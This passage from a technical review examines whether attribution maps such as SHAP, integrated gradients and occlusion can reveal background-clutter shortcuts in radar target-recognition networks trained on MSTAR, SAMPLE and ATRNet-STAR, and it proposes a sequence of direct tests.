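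Many researchers use localisation scores to grade maps, assuming that a good map highlights the object. Bauer and colleagues argue that a map may be valid even if it does not match an expert's expectations, because networks are unpredictable. They therefore use other tests to judge whether a map is trustworthy, and use localisation to describe where the network's evidence lies.

This is the right order, but it works only if the other tests can show that the map is trustworthy and does not merely copy the chip's brightness.

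### Nine methods on six radar networks

Bauer and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to SAMPLE, a dataset of paired synthetic and measured chips. They trained six networks on synthetic chips without augmentation: VGG16, VGG13, EfficientNetV2-S, EfficientNet-B0, MnasNet and ShuffleNet. The networks vary in size from 0.35 million weights (ShuffleNet) to 134 million (VGG16). Accuracy on measured chips ranged from 87.3% for EfficientNet-B0 to 94.0% for VGG13.

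For each network, the researchers made maps of 400 chips with nine methods: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, deconvolution, DeepLIFT, occlusion, feature ablation, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference image back through the network. Feature ablation hides small, non-overlapping patches. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over several noisy reference images, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear formula, much as LIME does. The researchers report a sample of 400 chips but also describe it as 20 per class, which would make 200 for ten classes. They used the software's default settings throughout.

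On visual inspection, the maps appeared concentrated near the target, and the larger networks' maps looked cleaner. For an M35 truck, all nine VGG16 maps had a bright spot at the tip of the vehicle. The KernelSHAP maps were blurrier because the squares that the method hides covered both target and background.

The maps were then graded on four measures: faithfulness correlation, average sensitivity, sparseness (how concentrated the map is on a few pixels) and random logits. The random-logits test compares a chip's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class, and the two should differ.

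No method was best throughout. MnasNet's maps were among the least faithful with most methods, but were much more faithful with Input×Gradient. Only the two EfficientNets seemed to have faithful maps under deconvolution, while all six networks seemed to under feature ablation. The plain gradient scored low on faithfulness for every network and fairly high on sparseness.

Some of these differences follow from the formulas. Feature ablation hides pixels and records how much the score falls, which is almost what faithfulness correlation measures. The plain gradient map shows only the size of each derivative, so it can't distinguish a pixel that supports the class from one that counts against it. Sparseness may not make a map better here, because a correct map of a network that uses the whole meadow has to be spread out.

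Bauer and colleagues then used four measures of localisation on the target and the shadow: relevance rank accuracy; the area under the curve, which is 1 if every pixel in the region ranks above every pixel outside it; the average standardised map value in the region; and the information gained over a random map. Most maps favoured the target over the shadow. The difference was clear for VGG16, whose area under the curve for the target was almost 1, and much less clear for MnasNet. Bauer and colleagues conclude that VGG16 relies more heavily on the target than MnasNet does.

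That conclusion is plausible, but MnasNet's maps had low faithfulness scores with most methods in the same study, so their weaker focus could be a fault of the maps. The preference for target over shadow is also partly due to the black reference images, as Bauer and colleagues warn, and the masks may add to it. The masks were made with a program rather than from 3D models. The program cleans the image and selects pixels that stand out from their surroundings, so the target mask tends to contain bright pixels, which Input×Gradient and similar methods favour anyway.

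The results are less informative about clutter, because even a perfect area under the curve for the target does not mean that the ground contributes little. If the 625 tank pixels each have the value 1 and the other 15,759 pixels each have the value 0.05, every tank pixel ranks above the rest, yet 56% of the total lies outside the tank. The training chips also had simulated ground, so these networks, unlike those trained on MSTAR, had little chance to learn which patch of real grass went with which vehicle.

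Explanation methods also disagree outside radar. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If two radar maps disagree this much, at most one of them can rank the pixels correctly by importance.

### Testing the tests

Klotz and colleagues tested both explanation methods and the measures used to judge them. They applied ten measures to five methods (Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) on three collections of optical satellite images labelled by land cover. They rated each measure by disturbing the images or the network's weights. A slight disturbance that left the predicted class unchanged should hardly affect the measure, while one that changed the class should affect it strongly. A measure that always behaved this way would score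 1.

| Kind of measure | Reliability of the two measures tested |
|---|---|
| Stability | 0.79 and 0.68 |
| Randomisation | 0.68 and 0.60 |
| Complexity, including sparseness | 0.63 and 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 and 0.56 |
| Localisation | 0.52 and 0.51 |

Localisation did worst because a single land-cover class can fill an image. Every highlighted pixel then lies inside the mask, and any map gets a perfect score. A vehicle is too small to fill a radar chip, but clutter covers roughly nine tenths of an MSTAR chip, so even a random map would score about 0.9 for clutter on relevance rank accuracy.

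Repeated texture interfered with faithfulness measures. In one image of farmland, removing the most relevant 10% of the pixels left the network's confidence at 98%, and removing half left it at 64%. Grass on a radar chip repeats in the same way, so a map that correctly shows a network using the background as a shortcut could look unfaithful. The reliability of one faithfulness measure was 0.61 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and filled with black, but 0.75 when the least relevant were removed first and filled with the mean.

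Relevance propagation can also mislead because it divides a fixed total of relevance among the pixels, so a large region gets less per pixel than a small one. In one image, the farmland and urban classes had similar scores, but the values reached only 0.02 on the farmland and 0.18 on the smaller urban area. A meadow around a tank would look unimportant for the same reason.

Klotz and colleagues also evaluated maps of random numbers. These ranked first for average sensitivity on two of the three datasets and in the random-logits test on all three. The average scores over all ten measures were 0.65 for Grad-CAM, 0.58 for DeepLIFT, 0.57 for occlusion, 0.52 for relevance propagation, 0.50 for LIME and 0.46 for the random maps.

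Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point, and stability and randomisation measures for grading maps. Grad-CAM seems sensible for land cover, where a class can fill many cells of the coarse grid, but less so for a tank smaller than one cell. Recommending it also conflicts with the radar comparison by Su and colleagues, who found Grad-CAM the least stable of their eight methods. The recommendation of stability and randomisation measures is based on how consistently they behave, and Klotz and colleagues themselves warn that consistency does not make a measure valid. For example, random maps scored better than real methods for stability.

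### A limit on integrated gradients and SHAP

Some of the trouble is mathematical, and better software will not remove it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the reference images. If the score is a sum of functions of single pixels, a linear method gives each pixel the value it would get if its own function were the whole score. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which are often cited as reasons to trust these methods.

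Take a grass pixel of brightness 0.2, with black as the fill value, and two networks. The first ignores the pixel. In the second, the pixel's contribution to the score follows straight lines between these points:

| Brightness of the pixel | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The pixel's contribution is the same at a brightness of 0.2 as at 0, so a complete and linear method gives the pixel zero attribution in both networks. However, brightening the pixel from 0.2 to 0.25 raises the second network's score by 0.5 and leaves the first network's score unchanged, a difference that the pixel's attribution does not show.

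Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour, provided that the networks can represent piecewise linear functions, as common ones can. If someone uses the attribution to decide whether a network depends on a pixel, the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin. The result extends to groups of pixels.

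Trained networks may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ten networks for each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, they tested whether attribution methods could predict if changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range would noticeably change the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and so did two simpler methods, the plain gradient and LIME. On tabular data with few columns, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The plain gradient is also provably reliable if the change is small enough.

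The theorem covers only complete and linear attribution methods, and it concerns what someone can infer from the attribution alone, without running the network again. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Single-pixel experiments on small photographs provide little evidence about whether a Shapley value for the whole clutter region is useful, although the theorem rules out a general guarantee.

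*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even for very simple functions, one group of correlated inputs is enough to make it impossible to score each input accurately. It also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of inputs. Since neighbouring radar pixels are strongly correlated, this is some support for scoring the parts of a vehicle together.

### Why criteria rank the same maps differently

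Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness tests can reverse one another's rankings even without measurement error. Their example has four inputs, which could be four parts of a chip. The network's score is 20 with all four visible, and hiding each part on its own lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Map's values for parts 1 to 4 | Squared error in predicting the four falls (lower is better) | Score lost with only the top two parts visible (lower is better) | Score lost with the top two parts hidden (higher is better) |
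|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map scores best in one column. The first map exactly predicts the effect of hiding any one part, but keeping only its top two parts preserves almost none of the score. The last two columns correspond to sufficiency and necessity, two of the four senses of "using" a region. The first column is closer to sensitivity, although it hides whole parts instead of changing them slightly.

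Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that they differ in which altered inputs they compare, what counts as a good result and how they combine the results. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle these choices because a map can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a highlighted turret could mean that the network fails without the turret or that it succeeds with the turret alone. On this view, the criterion should depend on what the explanation is for.

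Their case study is the notice that an American lender must send after refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and credit inquiries. Correcting either of the first two factors would help the applicant more, because it would remove all 4 points. The T72 result of Belloni and colleagues is similar. Their network needed target and clutter together, so a Shapley share would understate the effect of losing the clutter.

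The argument explains the conflicting rankings well, but it also lets researchers pick a criterion after seeing which one favours their method. Stating the intended use and the criterion before making any maps would prevent this.

### Asking a narrow question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that explanation is hopeless. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on enough altered inputs to answer it. For the question of whether a network's output depends on one input, they prove that a simple search of n random values never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

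1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the range over which the input varies, ε is the smallest change in the output that counts as an effect, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For ten pixels that vary independently, with δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

A question about radar images can take far fewer runs to answer, because a researcher can treat the brightness of the whole meadow as one input. With the same values, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. Changing thousands of pixels together can change the output faster than changing one, but even with L = 10, 57 runs are enough for a 90% chance. This tests only the overall brightness of the grass, so a network that had memorised the grass's texture could still pass. Putting the vehicle on different ground, as Peng and colleagues did, also tests for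 texture.

Attribution maps can help a researcher choose which regions to test first, since testing every combination of 16,384 pixels is impossible. If a map highlights one corner of the field, replacing that corner with other grass shows whether the network depends on it. This result does not depend on the map being accurate. A blank map is less helpful, because it is not a good reason to skip the test.

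## Whether these methods can detect a background shortcut

Skipping the test after a blank map would be safe only if maps reliably revealed shortcuts. Several groups have checked whether they do by planting a shortcut in the training images, so they knew in advance what a correct map should show.

| Question | Direct way to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the clutter reveal the class in this dataset? | Train and test a new network on the clutter alone |
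| How much does a given network depend on the clutter? | Change the clutter in the test chips and run the trained network again |
| Will this dependence lower accuracy elsewhere? | Test the network on real chips from a new scene |

Informative clutter, a network's dependence on it, and failure in a new scene do not always occur together. A network may ignore informative clutter because the vehicle is easier to learn from. A network that depends on clutter may lose little accuracy in a new scene with similar grass. Another may fail in a new scene because trees overlay the vehicle, even if it never used a background shortcut.

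Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) give an example with photographs of faces in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained one network to recognise blond hair on images in which almost all the blond people were women, and another on more balanced images. Simple classifiers could predict gender almost equally well from the internal features of either network, scoring 0.982 and 0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the balanced network's accuracy on the group it did worst on was much higher than the first network's. The first network relied on gender far more, even though both contained information about it.

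### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

The best-known planted-shortcut test is now several years old. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They marked the training images of one class with a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

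score = P(network names the marked class once the mark is added | it named another class before)

They counted networks that scored above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut and those below 0.1 as normal. The score measures this reliance directly, without an attribution map.

They then made maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

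| Maps compared | Guided backpropagation | The other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and a map of the tag alone, tag visible | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Normal network and a map of the tag alone, tag visible | 0.61 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, tag visible | 0.68 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, no tag | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 |

The first row shows that the maps highlighted the tag when it was visible. The second row shows that they also highlighted it for networks that did not use it, which is a false alarm. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the shortcut network (0.71).

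The low values in the last row mean that the two networks' maps differed even without the tag, but the maps of two normal networks may differ as much. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user who doesn't know about the tag would get no clear warning.

All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background. This result matters most for radar, because blur changes the texture of the surroundings without adding an object that a saliency map could outline.

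Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3, whether or not they knew that there might be a shortcut. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, knew about possible shortcuts and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user names. Radar researchers who suspect that a network relies on clutter are in the same position as the informed participants, who did not reject the shortcut network when they saw attribution maps.

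Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain evidence that people overlook. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to identify the kind of network from an integrated-gradients map. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On drawings of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of the maps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. On a second dataset, of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for images in which people could see no sign of a shortcut.

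This shows the information is there, but the classifier had learned from many networks with the same planted shortcut. A researcher with one radar network and an unfamiliar shortcut has no such training set. The lower figure for whole-image noise on the simple shapes also suggests that spread-out cues are harder to find.

### Newer tests

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence against gradient-based maps. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared in half of each, so it revealed nothing about the class. In the third, there was no watermark.

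The networks trained under the first condition used the watermark. Their score fell from 92.3 to 79.0 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect) on test images where the watermark was no longer associated with one class. Clark and colleagues applied five methods to all the networks, using the same test images: deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of relevance propagation. When the watermark was visible, its area received about twice the average importance, whichever network they explained.

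The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. The maps of networks trained without watermarks highlighted it most.

Part of the reason is the brightness bias that also makes Input×Gradient maps highlight bright target returns. Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding, which gave dark pixels high values without changing the information in the images. GradientSHAP and one version of relevance propagation then assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark.

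Their second experiment is the closest analogue to clutter. It used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, with the brightness of the whole picture as the shortcut. Half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. The networks came to depend heavily on brightness, and their score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when it was no longer correlated with the class. For four of the five methods, the importance of brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was and hardly differed between networks with and without the shortcut. The exception, deconvolution, gave brightness more importance in altered pictures than in normal ones only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

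All five methods pass signals backwards through the network, so these results may not extend to occlusion tests or Grad-CAM. But they show that a map of one network, viewed alone, can reflect the image more than what the network learned.

Attribution methods have produced better results with small planted patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested a method that maps which parts of the images influenced a prediction. As a patch became more common in the training images of one class, more of the strongest 10% of map values fell inside it, so the maps reflected the network's growing reliance on the patch.

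*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100% to test methods that score nameable concepts instead of pixels. The importance of the real concepts should fall as a network relies more on the shortcut. For one method tested on photographs of faces, their importance moved the opposite way (a correlation of −0.84) and peaked at 100%, where the network's accuracy on clean images had collapsed. Testing at a single rate could easily have missed this.

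### Why clutter is a hard case

The brightness and texture of a meadow extend over most of the chip, unlike a tag or a patch, which occupies one place. Hiding a small part of the meadow therefore barely changes its overall brightness or texture.

The 16-pixel-wide frame of ground that Shaya used contains 128² − 96² = 7,168 pixels. The 11-by-11 square of Belloni and colleagues covers at most 121 of them, or 1.7%. Suppose a network identifies vehicles only by the average brightness of this frame. A black square then lowers the average by about 1.7%, or 0.15 decibels. In the data of Li and colleagues, the signal-to-clutter ratios of the ten MSTAR classes span 7.4 decibels, so neighbouring classes are about 0.8 decibels apart on average. The square changes the brightness by less than a fifth of this distance, so the network would usually give the same answer, and the occlusion map would be almost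 blank even though the network used only the background.

Shaya trained a small network from scratch that reached 80.6% on full MSTAR chips. Results with this network show how much of the ground must be removed before the information is lost.

| Width of the visible frame | Visible pixels | Accuracy from the frame alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 14,080 | 75.6% |
| 32 pixels | 12,288 | 68.4% |
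| 24 pixels | 9,984 | 64.0% |
| 16 pixels | 7,168 | 61.8% |
| 8 pixels | 3,840 | 39.9% |

Halving the visible area, from 14,080 to 7,168 pixels, lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Narrowing the larger ConvNeXt's frame from 32 to 16 pixels removed as much ground as 42 of the small squares, but lowered accuracy only from 74.9% to 73.3%. These figures measure the information available in the ground.

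Maps that divide a score among pixels also spread the clutter's contribution thinly. If half of a network's score comes from a turret of 121 pixels and half from 14,700 pixels of clutter, each turret pixel gets, on average, about 120 times as much of the score as each clutter pixel.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that research on shortcuts has mostly assumed images in which shape is the dominant cue. It finds that image types that depend on texture suffer from low-frequency shortcuts, which are cues that vary slowly across the image. A meadow's average brightness is an extreme case because it doesn't vary across the image.

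Changing all the clutter at once avoids the dilution. Rescaling the clutter's brightness and shuffling its pixels in separate tests can show whether a network depends on brightness or texture, although shuffled grass is unlike anything in the training data.

Averaging maps over many chips can also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) calculates the mean map value in each segment of each image and collects the results in a table for the whole dataset. This revealed a shortcut that had very little effect on accuracy. On MSTAR, the target, shadow and clutter masks could serve as segments. But averaging removes only random errors, so if a method is biased towards bright pixels in every chip, the average will be too.

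Comparing networks can cancel some of that bias. Achara and colleagues rank the regions of the image by importance for three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut attribute. They subtract from the first and third rankings whatever a straight-line fit to the balanced network's ranking can predict, then calculate the correlation between the remainders:

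ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute)

A high value means that the tested network and the attribute network share priorities that the balanced network does not explain. In the strongly biased face and chest X-ray data, the values ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the training data became more balanced, they fell to clearly negative values for faces and towards zero for chest X-rays. Achara and colleagues interpret the fall to negative values as a sign of a local cue and the fall towards zero as a sign of a spread-out one.

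This needs a balanced network, which would be difficult to train on MSTAR. Eight of the ten classes contain a single vehicle, so it is hard to separate vehicle from ground without pasting vehicles onto other ground. ATRNet-STAR seems a better candidate because its scenes are labelled.

### False reassurance and false alarms

A map can miss a background shortcut or suggest one that the network does not use. If it highlights only the vehicle, readers may wrongly conclude that the network will work on any ground. In the brightness experiment, most of the maps did not reveal a shortcut that accounted for much of the network's performance.

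The opposite error is to mistake pixels that a map highlights beside the vehicle for a background shortcut. Some of these pixels may contain multipath echoes from the vehicle, so removing them could discard useful evidence. The radar places an echo at half its total travel distance, so an echo that travels 3 metres farther than the direct one appears 1.5 metres farther away, or about 7 pixels on an MSTAR chip.

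Pasting the vehicle onto other ground along with a margin of its original surroundings can help distinguish the two cases. Late echoes appear only on the side away from the radar, while the original grass lies on every side. If a narrow margin on the far side restores the network's accuracy and an equal margin on the near side does not, the network is probably using multipath or the radar shadow. If either margin helps, the network is more likely using the grass. The shadow complicates this test, so the researcher should keep it unchanged in both versions.

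### Retrained controls on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

Training a network on the background alone can test for a shortcut without attribution maps. Shaya reports that Zhou and colleagues did this in 2018 with MSTAR clutter and reached over 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In November 2026, Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt and extended it to ATRNet-STAR, averaging each result over three training runs.

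| Test | Guessing | Full chip | Background only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 10% | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 2.5% | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 2.5% | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

The first two rows show that the clutter clearly reveals the class in both MSTAR and the newer dataset. Like other retrained controls, they measure whether the clutter contains class information, not how much the networks trained on full chips used it.

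The "target only" column heading is also slightly inaccurate, because the squares include nearby ground and shadow. On MSTAR the square contains 4,096 pixels, of which a tank covers about 15%. On ATRNet-STAR the square is 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the square is outside the box.

On MSTAR, "background only" may also include a little of the vehicle's shadow. The visible frame begins about 9.7 metres from the centre of the chip. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a point 3 metres above the centre casts a shadow 11.2 metres long, so the tip can reach the frame. This could help a network recognise a few tall vehicles, but it hardly explains the 73.3% result.

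The last row gives better evidence that networks use the ground. Its networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on a factory, a city and woodland. Removing the outer ground raised accuracy in all three test scenes, and by 8 percentage points overall. If the full-chip networks had ignored the outer ground, removing it should have made no difference.

It is less clear how the ground caused their errors. The networks may have associated certain ground with certain vehicles, or unfamiliar buildings may have disrupted their classification. The results from the background-only networks make the first explanation plausible. These networks identified 75.6% of held-out chips from the training scenes but only 6.9% in the new scenes, barely more than the 5.2% that networks achieved from the position of the mask. The ground therefore held much class information that did not carry over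 to the new scenes. Checking which wrong classes the full-chip networks chose would test this explanation more directly.

Background shortcuts also explain only part of the failure, so a network without one could still fail badly in a new scene. The full-chip networks dropped 74 percentage points in the new scenes, from 96.8% to 22.8%, and the target-only networks still dropped 64, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of the target-only drop may come from the ground that remains inside the square, and some from obstacles that block the beam or overlay the vehicle.

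Shaya ran the same controls on SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images.

| Test | Input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | Background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | Background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Full chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Target only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher on the background alone in the two standard tests, with almost the same accuracy on full chips. Shaya concludes that it relies on the background more. The result shows only that SARATR-X extracts more class information from the ground when it has nothing else to learn from. In the new scenes, removing the ground raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a gap too small to establish that they use the background differently. Either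 way, pretraining on radar images did not remove the problem. Shaya suggests that such pretraining may teach a network to represent terrain texture well, but has not tested this.

### SHAP as evidence that debiasing worked

Researchers who train networks to ignore clutter often present attribution as proof of success. Jang and colleagues did this for IRASNet, which uses masks of the target and shadow to learn which parts of its feature maps to suppress. They summed the absolute SHAP values in each region of the measured SAMPLE chips and compared IRASNet with three other methods. They also pasted the vehicles and shadows onto real rural and urban ground from MSTAR's large scenes. In another test, they made the original clutter 3 decibels stronger relative to the vehicle.

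| Method | Clutter share of SHAP values | Accuracy, original ground | Accuracy, other ground | Accuracy, clutter 3 dB stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN (adversarial training) | 36% | 91.5% | 86.5% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive feature alignment | 28% | 86.2% | 84.7% | 45.1% |
| HDANet | 20% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 62.5% |
| IRASNet | 6% | 96.0% | 93.4% | 70.4% |

IRASNet has the smallest clutter share and the highest accuracy in every column, but clutter share is a poor guide to robustness. On different ground, IRASNet lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, more than HDANet (1.2) or contrastive feature alignment (1.5), whose clutter shares are several times larger. With stronger clutter, it lost 25.6 points, almost as many as DANN (26.9).

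The way Jang and colleagues processed the SHAP values may have hidden a cue spread over many pixels. They excluded values more than 40 decibels below the maximum as negligible. If they used the same decibel formula as for the signal-to-clutter ratio, this removed every pixel below 1% of the maximum. In the earlier example, where the turret and the clutter each supplied half of the score, a clutter pixel had 0.8% of the value of a turret pixel, so the cut would have removed all the clutter and reduced its share to zero. It is unclear whether the cut affected the shares in the table or only the pictures.

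Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values in a similar way. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two related images similar internal features and unrelated images different ones. For one chip, the loss is

L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ))]

where s⁺ is the chip's similarity to its related image, the sₖ are its similarities to the unrelated images, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. In SimCLR, a standard version, the related image is an altered copy of the same chip. Both copies show the same ground, so the network can lower its loss by recognising the grass. Zhang and colleagues added pairs that show the same vehicle on different ground, and used other vehicles on the same ground as unrelated images. With these additions, relying on the grass raises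 the loss.

| Method | Standard MSTAR accuracy | Target's Shapley share | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 96.16% | 64.7% | 54.36% |
| Dual contrastive method | 96.24% | 84.0% | 94.35% |

The standard accuracies are practically equal, so the benchmark alone would not have shown the improvement. The Shapley shares changed in the right direction but are a poor guide to its size. The background share fell by slightly more than half, from 35.3% to 16.0%, while the accuracy loss from swapping backgrounds fell from 41.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

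The swap favours the new method, because its training included the same kind of composite image. SimCLR was not trained on pasted vehicles, and some of its errors may come from the edges of the cut-outs. The new backgrounds also came from other MSTAR classes instead of a different place. Even in this favourable test, accuracy on the BRDM2 fell from 97.4% to 82.8%, a weakness the average does not show. Belloni and colleagues had also found signs of a background shortcut for this vehicle.

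A network with a low clutter share still needs to be tested in new scenes, where the ground may have stronger echoes or obstacles that no fill value represents. A debiasing method that learns from masks may also lower the share on familiar chips without learning to separate vehicle from ground when the contrast between them changes.

### A sequence of tests

The methods can support one another if the tests that change the clutter come before any conclusion from a map.

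1. **Measure what the clutter reveals.** Train new networks on the ground alone, with the same square cut from every chip. If the vehicles are off centre, also train a network on the position of the square. Accuracy near guessing means that the visible ground offers little for a shortcut. Higher accuracy means that the trained network needs testing.

2. **Exchange the ground under the trained network.** Paste each vehicle, with its shadow and a small margin, onto ground from its own class and then onto ground from another class. Suppose accuracy is 99% on the original chips, 95% on ground from the same class and 60% on ground from another. Pasting then accounts for about 4 points of the loss and the change of ground for about 35. If most of the new errors name the class that the ground came from, the network has learned a background shortcut. If the errors are scattered over all classes,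 the new ground may simply confuse it.

3. **Find out which property of the ground matters.** Change the brightness of all the clutter, then its texture, and record the differences between class scores as well as the answers. Shapley values for target, shadow and clutter can show how the regions combine, but the researcher should calculate them with at least two fill values.

4. **Check the maps on a planted shortcut.** Brighten the clutter of one class by 1 decibel (12%) in a copy of the training data, train several networks on it, and confirm with the spurious score that they learned the shortcut. Repeat with 2 and 3 decibels. If a method's maps look the same for these networks as for networks without the planted cue, its maps of the original network offer no reassurance about clutter brightness.

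5. **Use the remaining maps to choose further tests.** A highlighted strip beside the vehicle, for example, calls for the comparison of near and far margins. Averages over many chips are more useful here than a few clear examples.

6. **Test in a real new scene.** Compare full chips with target-only chips, as Shaya did, and report each scene and class separately. A gain from removing the ground suggests that the ground misleads the network. If accuracy stays low without the ground, the network has other problems too.

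MSTAR can't be used for the last test because its vehicles stand in a single grassy scene. The closest substitute is to paste the vehicles onto images of other ground, but this leaves out the effects of trees and buildings that block the radar beam or add their own echoes. ATRNet-STAR includes scenes with trees and buildings, but its vehicles are civilian, so its results don't directly show how a network trained on MSTAR's tanks would perform in other scenes.
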